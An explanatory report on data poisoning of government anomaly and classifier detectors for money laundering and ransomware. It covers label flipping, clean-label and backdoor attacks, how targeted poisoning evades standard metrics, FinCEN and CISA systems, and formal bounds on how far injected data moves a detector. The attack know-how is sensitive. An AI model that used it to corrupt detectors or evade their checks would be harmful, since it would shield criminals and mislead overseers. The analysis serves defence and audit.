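# Data poisoning of government AI for detecting money laundering and ransomware

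## How detection models learn and what poisoning does to them

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine learning model's training data so that the model later makes errors the attacker wants. This is a risk for governments because they use such models to find money laundering in bank reports and to stop malicious software on agency networks, and part of the training data for both jobs comes from outside government. Banks write the reports, and criminals make the laundering payments and the malicious software.

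Money laundering means moving illicit funds to hide where they came from. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) cites a United Nations estimate that 0.8 to 2 trillion dollars are laundered each year, or 2 to 5% of the world's output. Ransomware is malicious software (malware) that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. In both fields, a detector is a machine learning model that scores a transaction, account, file or network event as suspicious or not.

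### Training a detector

Most detectors learn from labelled examples. Engineers collect past cases, turn each one into a list of numbers called features, and attach the recorded answer, the label. For a payment the features might include the amount, the hour and how many accounts paid into the same account that week; for a file, its size and the operating-system functions it calls. A training program then searches for the model settings, or parameters, that produce the least error on those cases. With *n* examples, features *xᵢ* and labels *yᵢ*, it picks the parameters θ that minimise

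(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*θ(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

where *f*θ(*xᵢ*) is the model's score for example *i*, and the loss *L* is large when score and label disagree. In this basic form every example carries equal weight. Nothing in the sum depends on who supplied an example or whether its label is true, and poisoning needs no other opening than that.

The trained model gives each new case a score, say between 0 and 1. The operator sets a threshold, and any score above it raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more crime but wastes more staff time.

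An anomaly detector works without labels. It learns what is normal and flags departures from it. If an office computer's programs usually alter about 50 files an hour and almost never more than 65, a detector fitted to a month of that activity could raise an alert at anything above 65. Ransomware that encrypts thousands of files in a few minutes would trigger that alert, even if nobody had seen the strain before. The drawbacks are that most unusual events are innocent, such as a backup job or a house purchase, and that the detector treats whatever happened during the learning period as normal, including an intruder's activity.

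Detectors of money laundering and ransomware become less accurate as launderers change their routes and malware authors rewrite their code, so operators retrain them on recent data. This gives attackers a chance to poison the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how this can happen in industrial plants. Operators there often retrain detectors on data from the running plant because sensor readings drift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while that data is being collected can teach the detector to miss a real attack later. A model trained once on a vetted archive and then frozen would give attackers no such chance after training, but it would become less accurate every month.

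### One payment and one file

Suppose a small import firm receives twelve transfers from unconnected accounts in one week and sends nearly all the money to four other accounts the next day. Altman and colleagues call this a gather-scatter pattern. It belongs to layering, the middle stage of laundering, which comes after criminals bring the money into the financial system (placement) and before they spend it (integration). The bank's monitoring software scores the account and puts an alert in a queue. A bank investigator reads the account's history and either closes the alert or recommends a suspicious activity report (SAR), which a bank must file with the authorities when it suspects a crime.

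The SAR goes to a financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national body that receives and analyses such reports. In the United States this is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)* (2026), FinCEN stores these reports centrally, analyses them and passes the results to law enforcement. It received almost 28 million filings in the 2024 fiscal year, including currency transaction reports as well as SARs. Staff can hardly read that many with equal care, so an FIU has an obvious reason to want a detector that ranks them. In the invented case, an analyst opens the report on the import firm, finds that a second bank has reported one of the four receiving accounts, and sends both reports to investigators. Neither bank could have made the connection, because each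 sees only its own transactions.

The labels come from people's decisions. At the bank, the label is the investigator's choice to file or to close. At the FIU, it might be an analyst's referral or word from the police that a report was useful. A conviction would be better evidence, but it comes years later, if it comes at all. A SAR records only a suspicion. If engineers treat "SAR filed" as "laundering", the import firm gets that label even if the twelve transfers were deposits for a trade fair. The opposite error is also common. Altman and colleagues stress that much laundering goes undetected, so real data sets record many laundering transactions as legitimate. Because such data already contains honest mistakes, a reviewer who found a false label would struggle to tell whether an attacker had planted it. Labels may improve in time, since the US Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, the Congressional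 Research Service notes, formalised a mandate to collect data on how banks' reports contribute to investigative leads and successful prosecutions.

Suppose an employee of a government agency receives ransomware as an email attachment. Security software on the computer extracts the file's features before letting it run, and the detector returns a score of 0.93. The threshold is 0.80, so the software blocks the file. If the score had been 0.41, the file would have run. An anomaly detector might still have noticed the burst of file changes, but perhaps only after the ransomware had encrypted a few hundred documents. Otherwise, the agency would have discovered the attack when the ransom note appeared. Responders would then send a sample to a threat feed, a stream of malware samples and attack indicators that many organisations contribute to and share, and the next round of training would include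 the sample with the label "malicious".

Malware labels come from antivirus products, automated analysis and human specialists. Vassilev and colleagues use malware as their example of a setting where attackers can contribute examples without controlling the labels, because attackers can submit files to threat-intelligence platforms but antivirus signatures or some other outside method determines the labels. A malware label is also easier to check than a SAR, because the file stays the same and a second laboratory can run it again, whereas the meaning of a payment depends on facts that may not appear in anyone's records.

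### Poisoning, evasion and model theft

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive models by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Poisoning happens during training. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples. A related attack, model poisoning, alters the model's parameters directly.

Evasion happens after training and does not change the model. A ransomware author might rewrite a file until its score drops below the detector's threshold, but the detector still works as well as before on everyone else's files. Model theft, called "model extraction" in the taxonomy, means reconstructing how a model works by sending it queries and studying the replies. It does no damage by itself, but it is often a step towards other attacks because an attacker who knows the model can target it better. Poisoning is harder to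 repair than evasion, which engineers can address by adding the new file to the training data. To repair a poisoned model, they have to find the bad examples and retrain without them, and meanwhile every decision since the last clean version is open to doubt.

The 2025 edition is NIST's current final text. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026) have drafted the next edition under the same title. The draft keeps the same general hierarchy and is open for comment until 18 December 2026. NIST (2026) says in its bulletin that the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. These systems are quite different from a model that scores payments, so the 2025 categories remain more useful for detectors.

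An attacker might poison a crime-detection model to make it perform worse on everything. A hostile state might value this general degradation, but a launderer gains less from it. It is also conspicuous. Vassilev and colleagues observe that such attacks can usually be detected from the standard performance figures because they lower them so much.

Criminals have more use for a detector that fails only on their own payments or files than for one that performs badly overall. The taxonomy classes the first kind of failure as an integrity violation and the second as an availability breakdown. An attacker might also want to trigger so many false alarms that the real ones are hard to find and staff start to skim the queue or raise the threshold. The taxonomy counts this as an attack on availability too, and its example is an early study in which spam messages stuffed with ordinary words taught a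 filter to block legitimate mail. In anti-money-laundering (AML) work, excess false alarms can also burden the FIU, because banks may file SARs on them.

The techniques are easiest to see in miniature. Imagine a training set of 1,000 files, half harmless and half malicious.

*Label flipping.* Someone with access to the records changes the labels on 25 ransomware samples from "malicious" to "benign" without altering the files. The poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker has altered or added, is 2.5%. A model trained on this data will tend to classify similar ransomware as benign.

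In a clean-label attack, an outsider might submit 25 harmless programs that resemble planned ransomware in the features the detector measures. The antivirus products correctly label them "benign". No record contains an error, but the 25 new examples lower the model's scores for similar files.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker gets 25 files labeled "benign" into the training set. All 25 carry the same meaningless mark, called the trigger, which appears in no other file. The model learns to associate the trigger with safe files. It still scores ordinary files correctly, but it passes ransomware that carries the trigger.

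These categories overlap. Label flipping and clean-label attacks differ in whether the attacker controls the labels, while a backdoor is defined by what the model learns, so an attacker can plant one with false or true labels. According to Vassilev and colleagues, clean-label backdoors typically take more poisoned examples but rest on more realistic assumptions about the attacker. Backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs that the model scores later. Criminals can easily meet the second requirement, since a ransomware author writes the file and a launderer orders the payment, but getting into the training data is harder.

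### What an attacker could control and know

An attacker could reach that data by several routes, and they look different in the two fields.

| Route | Money-laundering detection | Ransomware detection |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted data | Launderers choose their own payments, and so influence what banks record and report | Attackers submit files to threat platforms |
| Labels | A corrupt or deceived bank investigator closes an alert or files a needless SAR | An outsider would have to mislead the products or analysts that assign labels |
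| A supplier | A vendor provides monitoring software or a ready-made model | A vendor provides the detector, or a feed provides its samples |
| Insider access | An employee of a bank, vendor or FIU edits stored records | An employee, or an intruder with an employee's access, edits the training store |

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three ways an attack can come through a supplier: through a contractor who trains the model for a client, a pretrained model that the client downloads and adapts, or the software libraries on which the client builds. Gao and colleagues judge that poisoning the code in these libraries requires the least from an attacker, who needs no access to the data or the model, and could affect the most victims.

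Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, names states, criminals, corporate competitors, insiders and attackers with few resources as plausible poisoners. Hershkovitz also argues that they may not have to break into anything, because leaving corrupted material where future systems are likely to pick it up can be enough. The memorandum's leading cases involve a chatbot, web-scale data sets, Wikipedia and a medical data set, and the argument is most convincing for data that developers gather from open sources. A threat feed that takes submissions from strangers is fairly close to that, but a SAR database is not, because an outsider's payments reach it only after someone at a bank has judged them suspicious. A launderer who wants to pass for a normal customer therefore has a more direct influence on the bank's detector,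 which also learns from unreported payments, than on the FIU's.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including the training data and the model's design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send inputs and look at the results. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, and may know which features the detector uses or hold data similar to the training set. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and justify white-box studies as tests against the worst case. An agency can therefore learn from a white-box study how much damage is possible, but much less about what an outside gang could do. Launderers also get less feedback than ransomware authors, who can see whether their program ran, because US law forbids a bank to tell customers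 that it has filed a SAR on them.

### Measuring the damage

Laundering is rare, which distorts simple measures such as accuracy. In the synthetic data sets that Altman and colleagues calibrated to resemble real banking, between 1 in 807 and 1 in 1,750 transactions is laundering. If, as a round figure, 100 in 100,000 payments were laundering, a detector that never raised an alert would be right 99.9% of the time.

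Recall and precision are more informative. Suppose there are 100 laundering payments, and a detector raises 400 alerts, 80 of which are correct. Recall, the share of bad items caught, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 80 out of 400, or 20%. Both change with the threshold, so researchers often report PR-AUC, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and is higher for better detectors. A common way to calculate it is to rank payments by suspicion and average the precision at each laundering payment. If a detector ranks ten payments and the two laundering payments come first and third, precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the second, so PR-AUC is 0.83. If poisoning pushes the second laundering payment down to fifth place, precision there drops to 2/5 and PR-AUC drops to 0.70.

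The more familiar AUC, defined in the NIST glossary, uses a different curve, which plots recall against the share of innocent items flagged. It can make a detector of rare crimes look better than it is. In the example above, the 320 false alarms are only 0.3% of the 99,900 legitimate payments but four fifths of the alerts staff have to read.

The poisoning rate can also be misleading when laundering is rare. If an attacker flips the labels on 50 of the 100 laundering payments in a training set of 100,000 payments, the poisoning rate is only 0.05%, but half of the known laundering is now labelled as legitimate.

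The main measure for attacks that protect one criminal's activity is the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's test items that the poisoned model wrongly passes. Suppose 5 of the 100 laundering payments belong to one gang, and the clean detector catches 4 of them but the poisoned detector catches none. The attack success rate is 100%, which should be compared with the clean detector's 20% miss rate on the same payments, because even a clean detector misses some crime. Overall recall falls only from 80% to 76%, and precision from 20% to about 19%, changes that an operator could easily mistake for normal monthly variation. A backdoor may cause no visible change. Gao and colleagues point out that testing accuracy on held-out data cannot expose a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

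Evaluators can also miss the loss if they draw their test set from the same corrupted records. Those records label the gang's five payments "legitimate", so the evaluators count 76 catches out of 95 known laundering payments, and measured recall stays at 80%.

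## What official documents show about government systems

US federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year, and bureaus describe planned systems when they ask Congress for money. Auditors check some of these lists and plans. These documents show that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian federal networks, was running machine learning on federal traffic by December 2024. They show much less about AI for detecting money laundering. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) holds tens of millions of reports that outsiders wrote and has set dates for new AI tools, but its latest budget request doesn't describe a working model that scores those reports.

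### FinCEN's reports and planned tools

FinCEN received nearly 29 million filings in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*. In its review of the year, FinCEN counts 4.8 million SARs, about a sixth of all filings, and 21.5 million currency transaction reports, which institutions must file when one person's cash transactions exceed 10,000 dollars in a day. This difference matters for training a model because a currency report is triggered by an amount, while a SAR depends on someone's judgement that activity is suspicious. About 335,000 institutions and other filers supply the data. Banks and other deposit-takers filed 2.8 million of the SARs, money services businesses 1.26 million, and casinos and card clubs 77,000.

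FinCEN's budget request sets out its AI projects for 2026. By the end of March, FinCEN planned to finish the infrastructure for running AI tools on these reports in its secure cloud. Between April and June, it aimed to release FinChat, which answers staff questions using the reports and other sources. Between July and September, it planned to give outside users a semantic search of SAR narratives, the free text in which filers explain what looked suspicious. It is unconfirmed whether FinCEN has released either FinChat or the search tool.

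Semantic search ranks texts by how close they are in meaning to a query. A search for "front companies" might find a narrative about a student who signs for six firms and cannot say what they sell, even though the query and the narrative share no words. Such tools usually use a language model to convert each text into a list of numbers, then compare the lists.

FinChat answers questions and the search ranks text against a query, so neither tool is a detector. FinCEN has not stated in the request whether it will train or adjust any model on SAR text. If the tools only retrieve SARs, a misleading SAR could distort particular answers but could not cause a lasting error in the model. If FinCEN does train a model on SARs, narratives written by outsiders become training data, and the experiments on poisoning language models become relevant.

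FinCEN may also want detectors, or may already have some. It is asking for $6 million and four more staff in fiscal 2027 to expand AI and analytics that speed up the detection and analysis of financial crime. It also says that "cutting edge technology", which it does not describe, helped it target more than 100 money services businesses near the Mexican border. That operation led to six notices of investigation and dozens of referrals for examination. *U.S. Department of the Treasury's AI Strategy for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Malik, 2025) includes models that find suspicious patterns in transaction data and help detect money laundering. It puts them in a single list of "current and planned" uses, so it is not evidence that such a model is running.

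Treasury's January 2026 inventory is more specific about the tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* (2026) reports 129 AI uses across the department, up from 54 a year earlier. The IRS accounts for 61 of the 129. One deployed IRS system assesses the output of several machine learning models to flag possible fraud, and a person then reviews the result. The article does not describe any FinCEN entry.

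Another agency may be more likely than FinCEN to have a government model trained on SARs. About 96% of the 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's data in fiscal 2025 came from federal partners with what FinCEN calls integrated access. The Treasury inspector general's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) reports that FinCEN gives these agencies entire copies of the data. Most of them import the copies into their own databases, and they can develop their own technologies for using the data. Eleven agencies had copies in 2019 and had given about 35,000 users access to them. FinCEN had not documented why it began offering copies or how it reviewed each request, and it had never re-examined whether an agency still needed its copy. It accepted the inspector general's recommendations and has begun to require a reassessment every five years.

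These findings concern who can read the data and are not evidence that anyone could alter the central database. But they mean that other agencies have had the SARs needed to train detectors for years, and FinCEN's budget would not describe any models those agencies built.

### Detection inside the banks

Most transaction monitoring happens before FinCEN receives anything. A bank sees all the payments its customers make through it, whereas FinCEN sees only what institutions report. Banks must find suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more and report them in SARs. An FIU such as FinCEN therefore depends on banks' models, which it does not own and cannot retrain.

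If an attacker poisoned a bank's detector, the main effect on the FIU would be missing reports. Suppose that banks file 400 SARs a year on the gather-scatter pattern seen in the import firm's account, and that one large bank files half of them. An attacker poisons that bank's detector so that it no longer flags the pattern. The FIU now receives 200 SARs on the pattern, all of them genuine. Sanitisation, which means searching the training data for suspect examples and removing them, would not help the FIU because the missing SARs were never written. If the FIU trains its own model on the SARs it receives, the model will have half as many examples of the pattern to learn from. Analysts could mistake the drop for a change in launderers' habits unless they noticed that other banks' numbers had held steady.

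When a bank's detector raises too many alarms, the extra suspicious activity reports (SARs) take up analysts' time. This damage is easier to see because the reports arrive at the financial intelligence unit (FIU), where someone can read a sample of them.

Errors can also return to the banks through FinCEN's publications. FinCEN publishes analyses of trends in the reports it receives and advisories on current threats, and it notes that institutions may use the advisories to support their monitoring systems. If SARs understate a laundering method, FinCEN's publications may understate it too. This feedback is much less direct than a model retraining on its own output, because it is slow and people write the publications. Banks also exchange information with each other. More than 7,200 institutions have registered to share information about suspected laundering and terrorist financing, and over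 65,000 SARs in fiscal 2025 referred to such sharing.

FinCEN also receives information from foreign financial intelligence units (FIUs). It belongs to the Egmont Group, a network of 182 FIUs, and in fiscal 2025 other members sent it 1,131 requests and 888 unsolicited disclosures. Those FIUs depend on reports from firms in their own countries, so a fault in a foreign bank's monitoring could affect what FinCEN receives, most likely because a disclosure is never sent.

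The dependence on banks' models may grow. FinCEN (2026) has proposed new rules for institutions' AML programmes, with the stated aim of making them more effective for the institutions and for law enforcement. Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI in fight against financial crimes* (2026) reports that two Republican members of Congress, French Hill and Warren Davidson, sent a letter on 9 June urging FinCEN to adopt a final rule that lets institutions use AI throughout these programmes. More AI in banks could well improve detection, but it would also mean that more of the information FinCEN receives has passed through a model first.

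### Machine learning on federal networks

CISA described seven active AI uses in December 2024. Two were writing and search tools for staff, and the other five handled data that came at least partly from outside the agency.

| Use | Stage in December 2024 | What comes from outside CISA | Where people review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection on federal network traffic | In operation | Traffic to and from participating agencies | Analysts investigate the anomalies that the model highlights |
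| Anomaly detection on critical infrastructure networks | Initiation | Traffic on the networks of operators that opt in | Analysts investigate the highlighted anomalies |
| Confidence scoring of threat indicators | In operation | Indicators that companies and public bodies submit | Analysts use the scores to decide what to read first |
| Finding personal information in those submissions | In operation | Notes attached to the indicators | Analysts confirm or reject each flag |
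| Malware analysis | Initiation | Samples from civilian agencies and infrastructure operators | Analysts use the model as one tool among several |

"Initiation" is an early stage of development, so in December 2024 the malware tool was closer to a plan than to a working system. CISA's analysts take malware samples apart by hand to learn how they work, and the tool is meant to speed that up with deep learning, whereas the detector in the earlier example blocked a file on an employee's computer. CISA does not present any of the seven as a ransomware detector, although a search for malicious activity on a network would include ransomware.

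Of the systems CISA lists, the one for federal traffic comes closest to a deployed government detector. Sensors record traffic to and from participating agencies and produce terabytes of logs a day. The models pick out trends and anomalies, which lets analysts narrow their search. They learn without labels, so label flipping cannot affect them, but outsiders generate some of the traffic they learn from. CISA does not publish which period's traffic a model learns from or how staff make sure no intruders were present during that period.

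Analysts who review the anomalies a model highlights can catch false alarms, but they may never see an intrusion that the model fails to highlight. This limits the value of human review against an attacker who is trying to avoid detection. CISA has some protection against such misses because its analysts also receive alerts from hand-written rules and can query the logs themselves.

Companies and public bodies voluntarily send CISA technical signs of attacks, such as the internet address of a server that controls malware, through a service called Automated Indicator Sharing. CISA gives each submission a confidence score using a decision tree, a sequence of simple tests, which takes account of whether anyone has observed the details before or CISA's analysts have verified them. It passes the scores on to the service's other members. CISA does not state whether specialists wrote the tests or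 a program learned them from past submissions. If specialists wrote them, there is no training data to poison, although a false submission could still mislead anyone who relies on its score.

CISA clearly describes one model that learns from outside material after deployment, and it is the least dangerous tool in the table. Organisations that submit indicators sometimes include names or addresses by accident. A language-processing model flags these, analysts confirm or reject the flags, privacy experts add comments, and the system learns from the feedback. Because outsiders write the text but CISA's staff decide the labels, an attacker would need a clean-label attack. A successful attack would gain a criminal little, because it would expose personal details without letting any malware through.

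All of these descriptions are two years old. The indicator service's future was uncertain by September 2025, when DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) warned that CISA could lose some of its ability to share threat information. CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), published a new inventory in January 2026 and revised it in July. The January version listed more than 200 active uses, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). FedScoop's coverage of both versions deals mostly with immigration and travel and does not mention CISA's cyber tools. It is unconfirmed whether the malware tool has since gone into operation.

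More recently, two CISA officials discussed the agency's use of AI at a conference in May 2026. According to CyberScoop's *CISA boasts AI automation improvements to threat analysis, mission support* (2026), they said AI automation had brought by far its biggest gains in security operations, where it helps analysts sort threats quickly. One of them, Tammy Barbour, said of adoption, "We're still kind of in our infancy." The event promoted UiPath, a company that sells workflow automation, and the officials also talked about data migration, contracting and finance. Their remarks confirm that CISA's analysts work with AI but don't establish that any particular detector is running.

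### Products that agencies buy

Ransomware damages individual computers and servers, which agencies usually protect with commercial software. This software, called endpoint protection, inspects the files and programs on each machine. The security company that sells it typically trains its models on files from many customers and on threat feeds, then sends updates to all customers. An agency can usually adjust the alert settings, list the programs it trusts and choose how the software responds to a detection, but it has no control over the training data.

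An attacker would have to influence the vendor's data to poison such a product. A successful attack could affect every customer at once, including agencies that had made no mistake. But one contributor's files are a tiny part of what a large vendor collects, and the vendor has good reason to check them because it loses business if its product misses ransomware. These products get the least human review, because they block or pass a file before anyone looks at it, and staff normally see only the blocked files.

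The public inventories reveal little about these purchases. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), lets agencies report some widely used kinds of commercial AI collectively, including cybersecurity controls. An agency certifies once that it uses AI for this purpose and need not describe each product, unless the use is "high-impact", meaning that its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Similarly, in 2024 CISA mentioned a commercial cloud security product that uses machine learning to keep data from leaking, but treated it as outside the reporting rules.

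Agencies do not always know that a product contains an AI model. IRS officials admitted to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, that they did not know ID.me, the company that verifies taxpayers' identities, was using AI (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Procurement staff explained that contracts specify results and often do not mention the technology. By May 2025 they had not tried to review all existing contracts, and thousands of contracting documents remained unexamined. Officials who do not know that a product uses AI cannot ask the vendor where its training data came from.

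### Gaps in the inventories

The IRS audit also shows how much an inventory can omit. In June 2025, the agency's internal list had 126 active AI uses, 65 of which were exempt from publication because they were sensitive or still in research and development. The internal list was also missing several AI tools, supplied under contract, that IRS criminal investigators use to gather online information and build cases. The investigators told GAO that the earlier reporting rules were unclear about commercial tools, that they might have held entries back to avoid revealing information outside law enforcement, and that they now planned to submit seven more. They also rely heavily on bank reports, and searched FinCEN's data in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025.

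Published entries can also be wrong. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined how DHS used AI for cybersecurity. The department's inventory listed two such uses, but officials told GAO that one of them was not AI. DHS had been reviewing entries without confirming that each one was AI. It has since told each of its component agencies to appoint someone responsible for accuracy, and GAO closed its related recommendation. This kind of error makes the government look more dependent on machine learning than it is, the opposite of the effect of the IRS's omissions.

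Entries can also be updated late or removed. In July 2026 DHS listed a translation tool for immigration officers as deployed since June 2025, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Until then, the public inventory had listed the tool as pre-deployment. DHS also deleted the entry for a customer-service tool at the airport security agency without explanation. A detector's absence from the current list is therefore weak evidence that no such detector exists. It is no evidence for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which the annual inventory does not cover. The inventory also leaves out AI that forms part of national security systems in any agency.

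Even a complete and accurate entry would not settle most questions about poisoning. OMB's form has fields for whether the agency bought or built the system, who the vendor is, when it went into operation, and what data the agency used to train, adjust or evaluate the model. It has no field for how often the model is retrained, who assigns the labels, or whether the agency keeps a clean earlier version to restore. For high-impact systems, agencies must also report whether there is a process for monitoring harm to the systems' performance and security. In 2024 CISA put none of its seven uses in the categories that preceded "high-impact". If it still takes that view, it does not have to report this for those uses.

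Some of this secrecy is sensible, because an attacker who knew when a detector was retrained and on what data would have moved from a black-box attack towards a gray-box one. But agencies can share with auditors what they withhold from the public, and GAO's DHS report is an example of what auditors can find. GAO assessed the tool that finds personal information in threat indicators against 11 recommended practices. DHS had fully implemented four and partly implemented five. It had not documented where the tool's data came from or assessed whether that data was reliable, which were the remaining two practices.

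CISA had fixed both by January 2025. It wrote a specification that traces the flow of indicators from outside partners into the tool, and a report that assesses the data using measures such as the rate of false detections. The specification would help investigators find the source of bad data after an attack. The false-detection rate is less useful for noticing an attack, since a targeted one may not change it.

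## How far bad data can move a model in theory

Agency inventories and audits show where outsiders' data enters government systems, but not how much bad data it would take to change a detector's decisions. Researchers have calculated this for some simple models. Their calculations depend on assumptions about what the attacker knows and controls, which fit some detectors much better than others.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

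The attacker chooses data but the engineers train the model, so the attacker has to work out in advance how training will respond. Researchers write this as one optimisation problem inside another. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, state it in a form that, with slightly simplified symbols, reads

max over *P* ∈ Φ of *A*(*T*, θ′), where θ′ minimises *L*(*D* ∪ *P*, θ) over θ

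The part after "where" describes the engineers' problem, which is to find the parameters θ′ that give the lowest training loss *L* on the clean data *D* together with the attacker's additions *P*. The part before "where" describes the attacker's problem. *T* is the set of cases the attacker cares about, and *A* measures how badly the trained model handles them. Φ is the set of additions the attacker can make, given how many examples they can supply, whether they control the labels and what the engineers would throw out. A launderer would choose their own gang's payments as *T*, while a saboteur would choose a representative sample of all payments.

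Suppose a detector uses one number per file and sets its threshold halfway between the average benign file and the average malicious one. Ten benign files average 2 and ten malicious files average 8, so the threshold is 5. The attacker wants a file with a value of 6 to pass. Adding one example with a value of 25, labeled "benign," raises the benign average to 4.1 and the threshold to just over 6. If the engineers discard every value above 10, the attacker needs four mislabeled examples at 10 to get the file through.

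Real models rarely allow such a shortcut, because the attacker has to retrain the model, or approximate retraining, to score each candidate *P*. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that the computation this requires has made heuristic attacks appealing, which find good poison but not necessarily the best. So a weak result from such an attack doesn't prove that a model is safe.

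*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) is the usual starting point for this line of work, though it cites earlier poisoning attacks on simple anomaly detectors. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Biggio and colleagues took an example from one class, flipped its label, and then changed its features in small steps, each time in the direction that most increased the retrained model's error. Researchers still use this two-level approach, in which the attacker chooses bad data by its effect on the retrained model. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) applies it to logistic regression, another standard classifier.

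Biggio and colleagues tested their attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they describe, adding a single image, about 1% of the training data, raised the error rate from between 2 and 5% to between 15 and 20%, considerably more than a random label flip did. Results varied a lot between runs because the data sets were small. The experiment is good evidence that a carefully chosen example does more harm than a random mistake, but little evidence of how much harm one file could do among the millions that a security company collects.

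### Dragging an anomaly detector

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out the attacker's best strategy against a detector simple enough to analyse exactly. The detector averages its training points to find a centre and flags any point more than a fixed radius *r* from it. It accepts any new point within *r* and updates the centre. The attacker wants it to accept a target point that is currently outside the boundary. The best strategy is to keep adding points just inside the boundary, on the side nearest the target, which moves the centre, and the boundary with it, towards the target.

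Let *n* be the number of original training points, *i* the number of points the attacker adds, and *D* the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii. (*D* no longer stands for the clean data.) If the detector keeps all its old data, each new point counts for less than the one before, and

*D* ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*), so the attacker needs *i* ≥ *n*(e^*D* − 1)

If the detector holds only *n* points and discards an old one for each new one, every attack point moves the centre by the same 1/*n* of a radius, and

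*D* = *i*/*n*, so the attacker needs *i* = *nD*

The second result is exact when the detector discards an average point and holds on average when it discards a random one. Kloft and Laskov also considered discarding whichever point was most similar to the new one, which might seem safer, but in simulations the centre still moved at a steady rate. With 1,000 training points, the formulas give these numbers:

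| Shift of the centre | Attack points needed, old data kept | Attack points needed, old data discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 198 | 180 |
| 1 radius | 1,719 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |

Keeping old data protects a detector well against distant targets but hardly at all against near ones. For the office computer in the earlier example, with a centre of 50 altered files an hour and a radius of 15, a detector would accept 1,000 an hour only after the centre had moved by more than 62 radii. Even if the detector discarded old data, an attacker who added one point an hour would need about seven years to move the centre that far. To get ransomware that encrypted 67 files an hour accepted, the same attacker would need to move the centre by only 0.13 radii, which would take 134 hours, although ransomware that slow would take a long time to encrypt many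 files.

So far the attacker has supplied every new point. In practice honest data keeps arriving and pulls the centre back. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the traffic and the detector discards old data, each new point moves the centre forward by ν/*n* on average, while honest points pull it back by (1 − ν)*D*/*n*. The two balance when

*D* = ν/(1 − ν)

The expected shift can never exceed this limit, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic can move the detector by at most 0.05 radii, and one who supplies 20% by at most 0.25. Moving it a full radius takes at least half of all traffic. The attacker's share therefore matters more than the number of points, so a detector fitted to a small office's traffic is easier to move than one fitted to a whole department's.

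Kloft and Laskov compared this limit with 2,950 real web requests and 20 types of attack on web servers. The attacks lay 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so the formula predicts that an attacker would need between 5.5 and 15.2% of the traffic. When they simulated poisoning for the furthest attack, it succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. This is close to the predicted 15.2%, but the formula assumes that the detector keeps accepting all honest traffic. Once the boundary moves far enough to exclude some of it, less honest data pulls the centre back and the attacker progresses faster. The resulting false alarms may also alert the operators, who can stop the updates.

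### Why rare classes are fragile

Detectors that learn from labels have a further weakness when crime is rare, because an attacker can mislabel a large share of the illicit cases by flipping only a few labels. If a share β of all cases is illicit, and an attacker flips a share *p* of all labels, choosing only illicit cases, then the share of illicit cases with false labels is *p*/β. In the earlier example of 100,000 payments, 100 of them laundering, flipping 50 labels gives 0.05% divided by 0.1%, so half the laundering payments would have false labels. If half of all the payments were illicit, the same 50 flips would affect only 0.1% of the illicit ones.

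An attacker can also label innocent payments "illicit". Thirty such payments would make up 23% of the model's 130 training examples of laundering. Staff could find them by rechecking those 130 records, but to find 50 laundering payments labelled "legitimate", they would have to search 99,950 records.

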